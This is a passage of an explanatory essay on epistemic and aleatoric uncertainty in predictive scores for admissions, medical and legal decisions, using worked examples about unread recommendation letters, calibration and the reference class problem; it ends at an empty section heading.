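# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Predictive Scores for High-Stakes Decisions When Information Is Missing

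## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and what does a score report?

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in an outcome, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of it. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers use the two terms to describe why a prediction may turn out wrong and whether more information would help. The distinction matters for predictive scores, which statistical models assign to individuals and which colleges, hospitals and courts use to decide whom to admit, treat or release. A score of 50% can reflect either kind of uncertainty or both, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

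### How a model produces a score

The developers of a predictive model start from past cases whose results they already know. Each case has inputs (also called features), which are recorded facts about it, and an outcome, which is the result the developers want to predict. For a college, the inputs might be an applicant's grades and a list of activities, and the outcome might be whether the college admitted that applicant, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set it out, is a search through a set of candidate formulas for one that makes small errors on the past cases. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each error, and the search looks for the formula h with the lowest average over all N cases:

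(1/N) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the inputs of case i and yᵢ for its outcome. The developers then apply the chosen formula to new cases, for which they have the inputs but not yet the outcome.

Suppose 40 past applicants had identical inputs, so any formula must give them all the same probability p of admission. The college admitted 10 of them. If the loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, the total error is 10(1 − p)² + 30p², which is smallest at p = 10/40, or 25%. So the next applicant with those inputs gets 25%, the admission rate among earlier applicants with the same inputs. Real models have too many inputs for exact matches like this, so their formulas estimate a new applicant's probability from what happened in similar cases.

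Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted patients into different categories could have given a different figure. Höltgen argues that every probability similarly depends on a choice of which facts about a situation to use.

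A score is the probability that a model assigns to a case, or the rank derived from it. Ranking keeps the order of the cases but discards the distances between them, so the applicants in 10th and 11th place may be one percentage point apart or thirty. To make decisions from scores, an institution can set a cut-off (such as a second reading for everyone above 40%), fill a fixed number of places from the top of the list, or give the score to a person who weighs it with everything else in the file. In each case, the institution also has to judge how bad the different mistakes would be, which the probability does not measure.

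### Two coins

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will come up heads. They say "50–50". He then flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it up and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly give the same answer. But the coin has already landed, so their uncertainty now comes only from not having seen the result, not from any randomness in the coin.

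Both answers are right, but looking can settle only the covered coin. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to randomness in the outcome, and it remains when everything in a stated set of information is known. For the coin not yet tossed, that set might include the coin's shape and weight, and a person who knew both would still have to answer 50%. Epistemic uncertainty is attributed to limited knowledge, and some further information would reduce it, such as seeing the coin under Spiegelhalter's hand.

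The words "a stated set" are needed because few things are random regardless of what one knows. Even roulette, the usual example of pure chance, can be partly predicted. Höltgen notes that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted the wheel better than chance, and used it in casinos.

Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric should not change how a person makes a simple bet. In the National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing earthquake risk methods used the same coin to argue that a rational person should bet the same way before and after the flip, as long as the result stays hidden. But people do not see the two situations as alike. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, review an experiment in which children aged four to six put out trays to catch a block that would come through either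 an orange or a green door. Most children covered both doors before anyone had drawn the block, but only one, apparently as a best guess, after the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden. Adults also word the two kinds of uncertainty differently, and tend to say "I am 90% sure" of a fact and "there's a 90% chance" of an event.

The panel's argument applies to a person who must bet now. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that decision makers can often refuse or delay a decision, or reduce their uncertainty first. The distinction is useful in practice mostly when they have these options. A bettor who may lift the hand covering a tossed coin should want to look before betting, but there is no result to look at if the coin hasn't been tossed yet.

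### Where the distinction comes from

The word "probability" has had both senses for as long as it has had a mathematical meaning. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* that when the modern concept appeared around 1660, it already covered both degrees of belief and the tendency of devices such as dice to produce stable frequencies over many trials. Blaise Pascal worked with both senses within a few years. He and Pierre de Fermat calculated how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, a problem about chance, and his wager concerned the existence of God, a fact that either holds or does not.

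Later scholars have disputed Hacking's date. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, reports that critics found similar ideas of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination. The double meaning persists today in forecasts such as "70 percent chance of rain tomorrow," for which Daston lists several readings. The forecast could mean that meteorologists are 70% certain, on the evidence they have, that it will rain, or that it rained on 70% of similar past days. Daston says the second reading is closest to the official meaning.

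Engineers who assess rare disasters built the two senses into their methods. The terms have been common in earthquake hazard analysis since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. A committee sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others formally defined them in *Recommendations for PSHA* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). It defined aleatory uncertainty as the uncertainty that is part of the model of the world and remains even when engineers know every number in the model. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model is valid and what its numbers are.

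One of their examples shows how the two combine. Suppose engineers are unsure how often a damaging event occurs at a site, and give a 40% probability to an average rate of once in 100 years and a 60% probability to once in 1,000 years. If such events occur independently, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate. Over 50 years, that chance is about 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower, for a weighted average of about 81%. The 40% and 60% reflect the engineers' ignorance of the rate, while the 61% and 95% reflect chance. If the engineers learned the true rate, their 81% would change to 61% or 95%, not to 0% or 100%, because they still would not know whether the event will happen. Budnitz and colleagues warn that giving the decision maker only the average is incomplete when epistemic uncertainty is very large.

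In machine learning, the distinction spread with *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which covered models that label the parts of a street scene or estimate the distance to each point in an image. Kendall and Gal treated aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, which more data would not remove. They found it was high at the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. They treated epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and wrote that it "can be explained away given enough data".

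A third coin, adapted from an example by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, illustrates this meaning. The coin may be bent, and nobody knows how. If every possible bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss is the average of them all, 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair. A few hundred tosses would show how biased the coin is and remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, but the next toss would still be a matter of chance. These tosses correspond to a model's training cases. If a model is trained on very few applicants from rural schools, much epistemic uncertainty remains about such applicants, as it would about the coin after two tosses.

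Hüllermeier and Waegeman define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of total uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. These are now the usual definitions, but researchers disagree about what should count as reducing uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that two categories are too few for what researchers want to describe.

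### Calibration

The usual test of whether scores deserve to be read as probabilities is calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies. In the standard illustration, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) also uses, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain. Formally, if p(x) is the score for a case with inputs x, and y is its outcome, then a model is perfectly calibrated when

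E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every score v that the model gives. The left-hand side is the average outcome among cases with score v, and since outcomes are 0 or 1, that average is simply the share of cases in which the outcome occurred.

The table below gives invented results for two models applied to the same 1,000 applicants, of whom the college admitted 200.

| Model | Score | Applicants with this score | Admitted | Frequency |
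|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| A | 20% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| A | 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| B | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but model B doesn't use the inputs. It gives every applicant the base rate, the overall share of applicants admitted, so its scores give no reason to prefer one file to another. If the staff had time to look closely at 200 files, the top 200 on model A's list would include 100 of the applicants whom the college went on to admit. A random 200 would include about 40 of them.

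*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits Morris DeGroot, Stephen Fienberg and Philip Dawid with the early argument that calibration is not enough, and illustrates it with two weather forecasters. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, and the other only ever says 0% or 100% and is always correct. Both can be calibrated, but they differ in refinement, which is roughly how far calibrated scores move from the base rate towards certainty. The squared error from the training example reflects this difference. It averages 0.133 for model A and 0.160 for model B, and would be zero for the forecaster who is always correct.

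Calibration is still useful to anyone who makes many decisions of the same kind. Höltgen shows that if scores are calibrated within each set of cases with the same stakes, the expected benefits add up to the total that actually results. For example, a college that makes offers to 500 people, each with an 80% score for accepting, can plan for about 400 new students, though it won't know which of the 500 will come.

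For the same reason, a calibration check cannot distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. If each of 1,000 fair coins is given a score of 50% for heads, about half will show heads, and the check will give the same result whether the coins have yet to be tossed or are already lying covered on a table.

### The unread letters

An admissions model might use applicants' grades and activities but not the recommendation letters in their files. Two applicants with the same grades and activities would then get the same score, say 50%, even if one teacher described an applicant as the best student in twenty years and the other teacher could barely remember theirs.

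Some of the uncertainty in that 50% may come from things nobody could have known in advance, and some from a shortage of similar applicants in the training data. The rest comes from unread letters, which a reader could open in a few minutes. Like the face of the covered coin, their contents are already fixed, but a letter seldom settles a case, and many would hardly change the score.

This uncertainty is not obviously epistemic or aleatoric. Reading the letter would reduce it, which suggests that it is epistemic, but training the same model on a million more applicants would not, which makes it aleatoric by Kendall and Gal's description. It is also unclear whether methods for measuring a score's uncertainty would account for the unread letter, or how anyone could measure the letter's effect without reading it. The college has more practical questions. How many of its scores would change enough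 to alter a decision if the letters were included? For which applicants is the score sufficient, and for which should somebody read the file first? Do the people who read the file make better decisions than the college would make from the score alone?

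## Is uncertainty from a missing input epistemic or aleatoric?

Some researchers call uncertainty from a missing input aleatoric, some call it epistemic, and others say it can be either, depending on the model. They mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which kinds of further information should count as reducing uncertainty. An invented example shows the arithmetic.

### Two groups with the same score

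A programme has 2,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B. A model predicts whether each applicant would do well in the programme. It doesn't use the applicants' files, and it gives everyone a score of 30%. In group A, a quarter of the applicants have strong files and a 90% chance of doing well, while the rest have weak files and a 10% chance. In group B, everyone has a 30% chance, whatever their file contains.

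| Group | File | Applicants | Would do well | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| A | Weak | 750 | 75 | 10% |
| B | Any | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

In both groups, 300 of the 1,000 applicants would do well, so the score is calibrated in each, and a calibration check gives the same result for both. But someone who opened the files could separate likely successes from likely failures in group A but not in group B.

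We can measure this difference with variance, the average squared distance between an outcome and its expected value. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so at 30% it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After a reader opens a file in group A, the probability is either 90% or 10%, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases. The remaining 0.12 comes from the differences between files. A strong file raises the probability by 0.6 and a weak one lowers it by 0.2, so the average squared shift is ¼ × 0.6² + ¾ × 0.2² = 0.12.

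Group A: 0.21 = 0.12 (removed by reading) + 0.09 (left)

Group B: 0.21 = 0 (removed by reading) + 0.21 (left)

Many machine-learning researchers measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Reading a file in group A lowers the entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.47, a reduction of 47%, compared with 57% for the variance, so the share of uncertainty due to the files depends somewhat on the measure. The groups also differ in hard confidence, the probability that the predicted class would stay the same once the file was read. With a cut-off at 50%, hard confidence is 75% in group A and 100% in group B.

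### The general formula

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, apply the same calculation to omitted variables in general. If x stands for the recorded inputs, Y for the outcome and Z for whatever the model did not see, then

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²]

This is the law of total variance. The first term on the right is the average variance left after someone learns Z, and the second is the average squared shift in the prediction from learning Z. In group A, these are 0.09 and 0.12. Both averages are taken over the values of Z among cases with the same x, so a missing input matters less when the recorded inputs already predict it. If teachers praised only students with high grades, the letters of applicants with equal grades would hardly differ, and reading them would remove little uncertainty.

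The formula uses the true probabilities, so the second term would remain even if the developers had unlimited training cases and had found the best possible model for the inputs they use. Gruber and colleagues make this point against a common view, shared by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, that developers using very flexible models such as neural networks can practically ignore uncertainty about the right type of model. That is safe only if the data include all the relevant inputs, measured without error, and a larger network trained on grades and activities would still lack the letters.

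Gruber and colleagues also warn that the formula describes an average, and that for some individuals the model without Z understates the uncertainty. This can't happen in group A, where every file leaves less variance than before. But suppose a model gives each applicant in a set a 10% chance of success, for a variance of 0.09. One in ten of them has a file that raises the chance to 55%, and the others have files that lower it to 5%. Reading the files reduces the average variance to about 0.07, but for the one in ten it rises to about 0.25, close to the maximum.

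*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about property. An apartment of 1,000 square feet is listed at $10 million. From the size and price alone, a sale looks almost impossible. If the apartment turns out to be a Park Avenue penthouse, the probability of a sale may be nearer to 50%, so the extra fact makes the outcome harder to predict.

The other warning is that with a yes/no outcome, the probability determines both the prediction and the variance. Learning Z therefore can't change the variance without changing the probability, whereas if the outcome were an exam mark, a file could show that a student's results were erratic without changing the expected mark. If learning Z does change the probability, it also changes the variance, unless the probability moves to the same distance on the other side of 50%, such as from 30% to 70%. The two terms must also add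 up to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at a score of 30%. If the developers learn that the files matter more than they thought, they also learn that less of the 0.21 is left over for chance. Gruber and colleagues see this as a further reason to doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### The case for each label

Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome given the inputs in use, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. By this definition, the whole 0.21 is aleatoric in both groups. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which is about choosing what else to find out about a case, similarly attributes aleatoric uncertainty either to intrinsic noise in the outcome or to features not yet observed. The argument for this label is that more training cases wouldn't reduce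 the variance. They would only make the developers surer that 30% was the right figure for these inputs. The drawback is that people also use "aleatoric" to mean "irreducible", yet in group A anyone with access to the files could remove more than half of the variance.

The argument for calling this uncertainty epistemic is that the file already exists, like the face of the covered coin. This label is closer to the older usage. According to Gruber and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty originally meant uncertainty that additional variables or additional data could reduce. The meaning narrowed with the rise of neural networks, when researchers began to assume that their models were flexible enough and only the right parameters remained to be found. Heiss and colleagues use the narrower meaning but acknowledge that some authors still call uncertainty epistemic if further inputs would reduce it.

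But without some limit, the epistemic label would cover almost all uncertainty, since even roulette is partly predictable with the right measurements. The 0.09 left over in group A might also shrink if someone knew that an applicant would fall ill next spring.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same letter would then be a source of epistemic uncertainty for a college that could open it and of aleatory uncertainty for one that had lost it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the two kinds are not absolute. They plot two classes of cases along a single input, where the classes overlap and a case in the overlap could belong to either. When they add a second input, a line separates the classes completely, and the uncertainty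 that was aleatoric with one input disappears.

The choice of label can also affect calculations. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that engineers may overlook this if they model it as randomness. Suppose 20 applicants from the same school all have a score of 30%. If their outcomes are independent, usually between 4 and 8 of them will do well. But if the missing fact is about the school, such as how strictly it grades, learning it might move all 20 applicants to 90% or all of them to 10%. The expected number is still 6, but the actual number will be around 18 or around 2, so a college that assumed the outcomes were independent would plan for a result that almost never happens.

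### Which data would reduce it?

If the label depends on what one can find out, a definition has to specify the kinds of data it allows. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition fails without this. The proof uses a small invented world, in which a model has one input, X, with two possible values:

- Before anyone collects data, a fair coin toss sets a hidden number J to 0 or 1, and J never changes afterwards.
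- In cases with X = 0, the outcome is a new fair coin toss each time, whatever J is.
- In cases with X = 1, the outcome always equals J.
- All the training cases have X = 0, but the developers want a prediction for a case with X = 1.

The training outcomes do not depend on J, so the best prediction stays at 50% however many training cases there are. But the outcome is not random once J is set, because anyone who knew J could predict it with certainty. A single case with X = 1 would reveal J and therefore the outcome of every later case with X = 1.

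Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which here is how much learning J would reduce the outcome's entropy on average. It would reduce it by the full 1 bit, so this measure counts all the uncertainty as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data would remove, and more training data would remove none of this bit. Young concludes that the measure and the definition contradict each other. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and an "acquisition class", the set of allowed ways to collect further data. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more cases from the same source would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce.

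The result weakens only gradually if the training data include a few cases with X = 1. In a noisier version, the outcome at X = 1 matches J 90% of the time, so about 0.53 of the bit is epistemic. If one training case in a thousand has X = 1, then by Young's bound at least a quarter of this epistemic part remains, on average, after 780 training cases.

One objection is that few researchers take the definition so literally. Most would say that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this concedes the point, because they then have to say which data. Developers also act on the literal version when they build systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases of the kind they already have. The reply seems right, though Young credits earlier versions of the underlying idea to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, among others.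 Young's new contribution is the proof that the standard measure and the standard definition can't both be kept.

The argument carries over to unread files if J stands for the contents of one applicant's file. No number of other applicants' records can reveal what is in that file, but opening it does. In group A, about 0.41 of the 0.88 bits would then belong to Young's third part, and in group B none would. The main difference is that one observation at X = 1 settles all later cases there, while a letter is informative about only one applicant, so the college must pay to have each new file read. The problem is hard to notice. Young points out that a model in this position passes every calibration check, and proves that disagreement among separately trained models can shrink to zero while the uncertainty remains.

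### More cases or more inputs

In a table with one row per applicant, developers can add rows (more cases) or columns (more inputs). Heiss and colleagues avoid the phrase "more data" because it covers both. They use the narrow meaning of "epistemic" and summarise the effects they expect as follows.

| | More cases | Better prior assumptions | More inputs | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Falls | Falls | Typically rises | Falls |
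| Aleatoric | No effect | No effect | Falls or stays the same | Falls strongly |

Adding inputs can raise epistemic uncertainty because fewer past cases then match each new one. In the earlier example, 40 past applicants with identical inputs gave an estimated admission rate of 25%. An estimate from 40 cases is typically off by about 7 percentage points. If the inputs also include a letter, which can be one of four equally common types, only 10 past cases match each new applicant, and the typical error rises to about 14 points. The letters may still be well worth adding, but a model needs more past cases to make use of them.

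Heiss and colleagues tested part of the table on six text-classification tasks, using ensembles, which are sets of models trained for the same task. When they trained on more examples, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks with an ensemble of 50 models and on five with an ensemble of 5. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose on some tasks and fell on others, which they attribute to poor initial estimates. They did not test the effect of adding inputs, and they call their evidence limited.

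They also note that it isn't always obvious whether new data adds a row or a column. A second blood test adds a column (another input) and reduces aleatoric uncertainty if a hospital treats each patient as one case, but it adds a row (another case) and reduces epistemic uncertainty if the hospital treats each measurement as a case.

*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directions in experiments. In one, where models sorted insects into ten classes, training on 20 times as many cases did not make up for less informative inputs. A model that used photographs and the place of capture reached 59.0% accuracy after training on 20,000 insects, while a model that used DNA sequences reached 84.5% after training on 1,000.

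Their medical experiment shows that the value of an input also depends on the case. The researchers trained models on hospital records to tell eight diseases apart, first using basic information such as age, weight and blood pressure, then adding laboratory tests, and then cultures of microbes. They report recall, the share of patients with a disease whom the model correctly identified. For alcoholic cirrhosis of the liver, recall was 1% with the basic information, 59% with laboratory tests and 62% with cultures as well. For *E. coli* infections, it was 0%, 2% and 40%. The cultures made little difference for cirrhosis patients, much like the files in group B, but greatly improved detection of the infections. Recall does not measure uncertainty directly, and it can fall when inputs are added, as it did for hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), from 77% to 66% with the laboratory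 tests.

Hoarau and colleagues use the distinction to decide what data to collect. For each new case, the model produces a list of answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. If the list has more than one answer, their procedure compares the two kinds of estimated uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is at least as large as aleatoric uncertainty, the next step is to collect more labelled training cases. Otherwise, it is to obtain the next kind of input about the case at hand. The procedure therefore treats high aleatoric uncertainty, which many textbooks would call irreducible, as a reason to gather more information about the case.

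The 30% example shows a weakness in the procedure. In both groups the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.21 before anyone reads the files, so a rule based on its size would request the files for everyone, including the 1,000 applicants in group B. Hoarau and colleagues prove that adding another kind of data never raises the average entropy, and lowers it by exactly the amount of information the new data provide about the outcome beyond what the earlier data provided. That amount can be zero, and the size of the aleatoric uncertainty does not show whether it is.

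### Which answer helps someone who must decide

Suppose the programme has 250 places and fills them all from group A. If the staff rely only on the score, they have to choose at random, and about 75 of the 250 will do well. If they read the files and admit applicants with strong ones, about 225 will do well. If they fill the places from group B, they should expect 75 to do well whether or not they read the files. Retraining the model on more past applicants, without their files, would not help in either group.

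Either of the usual labels could mislead the staff. If the developers called the uncertainty aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, the staff might leave the files in group A unopened. If the developers called it epistemic, the college might pay for more past records, or have someone read all the files in group B. A separate category for missing-input uncertainty is more useful. It covers the uncertainty that would disappear if someone supplied facts about this case that exist but were not given to the model. This follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's practical reason for using labels, to make clear which uncertainties people can reduce, and adds Young's requirement to name the data that would reduce them.

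The answer can then differ between two institutions that use the same score for the same applicant. A college that has the file can remove 0.12 of the variance in group A by reading it. A scholarship fund that receives only the grades, and has no right to ask for the file, must treat the full 0.21 as chance.

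## What does a score say about one person?

Before anyone opens an applicant's file, a college has only a score based on other people's results, and that score may not apply to the applicant. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) argue in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* that such a score applies only to groups. They trained a model to predict whom a selective US university would admit, without using applicants' recommendation letters or transcripts. They propose sorting applicants into ten pools by score and telling admissions staff about the pools instead of individual probabilities.

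### The nine-and-one pool

Suppose the university admits 90% of the applicants in a pool. Lee and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, nine in ten applicants may each have been certain to get in and the rest certain not to, so nobody had a 90% chance. They conclude that the probability "only makes sense if we think about pools of applicants". They take this possibility seriously because they conjecture that much of the uncertainty in their scores is epistemic and comes from the model having little information about applicants' qualifications.

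In a second pool, all ten applicants might really have a 90% chance, perhaps because luck plays a part in the final choice. Both pools should produce nine admissions on average. The pool with nine certain admissions produces nine every time. In the second pool, if the applicants' chances are independent, all ten get in about 35% of the time, exactly nine about 39%, and eight or fewer about 26%.

But the pool may not contain exactly nine such applicants every year. If the ten are drawn at random from a large population in which 90% are certain to get in, some pools will contain ten of them and others eight, in the same proportions as before. The two kinds of pool then produce identical records, however many years of results the university collects. Other mixtures would fit the same record, such as one in which half the applicants have a 100% chance and half have 80%.

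The university could tell the pools apart if two committees independently judged a copy of each file. The committees would always agree if every result were certain in advance, but only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) if every applicant had a 90% chance with each committee. An ordinary admissions record contains only one decision per applicant.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure an individual probability from data, only the average outcome in a large enough reference class, which is a group of cases treated as alike. These averages can still prove a model wrong, as in a calibration check, or show that a figure is too coarse. If applicants in the pool with strong letters always got in, 90% would be the wrong figure for anyone who had read those letters. Someone would have to sort the applicants by their letters to discover this, because the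 pool's overall record does not separate them.

### One person, many groups

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that we can find the probability of a single event only by placing it in a class, and that the same event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. This is the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a hypothetical example in which 3% of smokers have lung cancer, but only 0.1% of people who exercise regularly do. Neither figure is obviously the right one for a smoker who exercises regularly.

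Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate Karl's risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually give different answers, and neither accounts for both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam.

Using more facts about a person doesn't necessarily lead to a final estimate of their risk. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, an insurer might find people of the same age and sex who smoke, drink and exercise as much as Sam does, and use their death rate. The result depends on which facts the insurer chose, and it leaves out everything else about Sam. Each further fact defines a smaller group, often with a different death rate, until Sam is the only member. The rates might settle before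 then at what Dawid calls a "deep" risk, but he sees no clear reason why they should and little evidence that they do. With enough detail, the rate might become 0 or 1.

Developers face the same choice when they select a model's inputs. The 90% pool is a reference class, and adding the letters as an input would move some applicants into other pools. Replacing individual probabilities with pools does not avoid the problem, because an applicant could still ask why the decision should depend on this pool rather than one that took account of the letters.

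The philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes two versions of the reference class problem. As Höltgen explains them, the first is which class gives an event's single true probability, and the second is how to choose a class in practice. Höltgen holds that models construct probabilities, so there is no single true figure to find, and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. This answers the first version better than the second, since a college still has to decide which inputs to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that institutions making many predictions at once can use statistical tools to minimise the problem efficiently across all of them, but that these tools cannot solve it for one individual.

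### A degree of belief about this applicant

The opposing view is that 90% can be a statement about one applicant, because it is the right degree of belief for someone with particular evidence. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the applicant gets in, and the buyer knows only that the applicant is in the 90% pool. The fair price is £90 in either kind of pool. In the nine-and-one pool, someone who knew all the hidden facts would value nine of the ten tickets at £100 and the other at nothing, but a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay the average, £90. Despite the hidden facts, 90% is still right for that buyer, just as 50% is still right for someone who hasn't seen how a tossed coin landed.

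Many people already use probability this way for settled facts. A defendant either committed the act or did not, and most scholars who apply probability to trials interpret it as a degree of belief based on the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller has proposed interpreting medical probabilities about individual patients the same way. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) objects that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations to rely on. The objection seems right, because a doctor who calls 3% a degree of belief still has to explain why it should come from the figures for smokers.

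Dawid offers a partial answer by testing forecasts for individuals against groups. Suppose forecasters must base every probability on the same body of information. Ordinary calibration is too weak a test, so Dawid requires the forecasts to match the frequencies in every subset that someone could select using that information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. If two forecasters both pass, their probabilities for the same cases must become nearly identical in the long run. For example, if forecasters know only which of nine violence-risk categories each offender is in, the only forecasts that pass give each offender the reoffending rate of their category, so that rate is also the individual's risk relative to that information.

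A forecaster with more information would give different probabilities to the people whom the first forecaster put at 40%, but those probabilities would still average 40%. Dawid notes that this is true even if complete information would make every outcome predictable. In the nine-and-one pool, for example, nine hidden probabilities of 100% and one of 0% average 90%.

The forecasters' agreement does not establish a definitive risk for any one person. It holds only in the long run, so a set of forecasts that passes the test would still pass if a few individual forecasts were changed. No method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass. The risk the forecasters agree on also depends on what information they are allowed to use.

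Some researchers have tried to express the difference between groups and individuals as a margin of error, which can mislead in another way. Dawid criticises an argument by the psychologist Stephen Hart and colleagues about a card game in which the player wins 75% of deals. They calculated a 95% interval of 74–76% for 10,000 deals, 66–82% for 100 deals and 12–99% for a single deal. Dawid considers the last interval meaningless because the success rate in a single deal can only be 0% or 100%. The player knows what is in the deck, so the chance of winning the next deal is exactly 75%. With an admissions score, there may be doubt about whether 90% is the right frequency for the applicant's inputs, but that doubt is no greater when the college is considering one applicant than when it is considering a hundred.

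The claim that the probability makes sense only for pools is therefore too strong. For someone who knows only the model's inputs, 90% can be a reasonable degree of belief about one applicant. Someone who has also read a damaging letter should no longer use that figure. The claim is still a useful warning, because people may mistake the score for a measure of the applicant's merit. Lee and colleagues note that a student in the highest pool is not necessarily a stronger applicant than one in the pool below.

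### The weight of evidence

Two people can have the same degree of belief but very different amounts of evidence for it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the weight of an argument. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

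Suppose an applicant's score is 50% based on grades and activities alone. A reader then finds a glowing letter and a poor essay, decides that they cancel out, and keeps the score at 50%. For Keynes, the weight of evidence has increased because both documents are relevant, even though the probability has not changed. If nobody had read them, the college would have had the same 50% with less weight behind it, and could not have told the two cases apart from the score alone.

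The fair coin and the possibly bent coin discussed earlier both had a 1/2 probability of heads, but the fair coin's probability has greater weight. Keynes, who makes the same comparison with two urns of black and white balls, rejects the idea that greater weight makes a probability more likely to be correct. Each probability correctly describes what the available evidence supports.

The philosopher James Joyce's *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) connects weight with stability, or how little a probability would move in response to new evidence. If the possibly bent coin lands heads on its first toss, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to about 67%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the probability is again 50%, but another head raises it only to about 50.5%.

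However, a score's stability depends on the kind of evidence that arrives. If a model trained on a million applicants gives someone a score of 50%, training it on another thousand would hardly change the score, but a single letter about that person might raise it to 80%. Saying only that the score has a lot of weight behind it would therefore be misleading. Keynes remarks that, in terms of frequencies, weight increases when we can use a narrower reference class inside the original one. Reading the letter narrows the class in this way.

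Keynes also describes weight in two ways that don't always agree. In one passage it is the amount of relevant evidence, and in another it is the balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. In the 30% example, the model has the same inputs for both groups, but relevant ignorance is greater in group A, where the unread files matter. A college deciding whether to read a file needs to know about this ignorance, which it can't detect by counting the inputs it already has.

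Keynes was unsure whether the weight of evidence had much practical importance. He saw no evident principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. He thought it plausible that people should consider weight when deciding what to do, but he found it hard to think of a clear example. Unread letters are a fairly clear example, as long as the college still has them and can read them before it decides.

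More evidence can also make forecasts worse in practice. Dawid considers Cain, a prisoner seeking parole, and argues that an assessor should ideally use the most detailed information available about him. But the more detailed the information, the harder it is to produce forecasts that match the frequencies, and professionals are often overconfident in such judgements. A court might therefore prefer a forecast based on a few simple facts, perhaps specified by law. Dawid accepts that a prisoner could then appeal on the grounds that the forecast left out something relevant, but the prisoner would have to make a good case for it.

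### The gatecrasher

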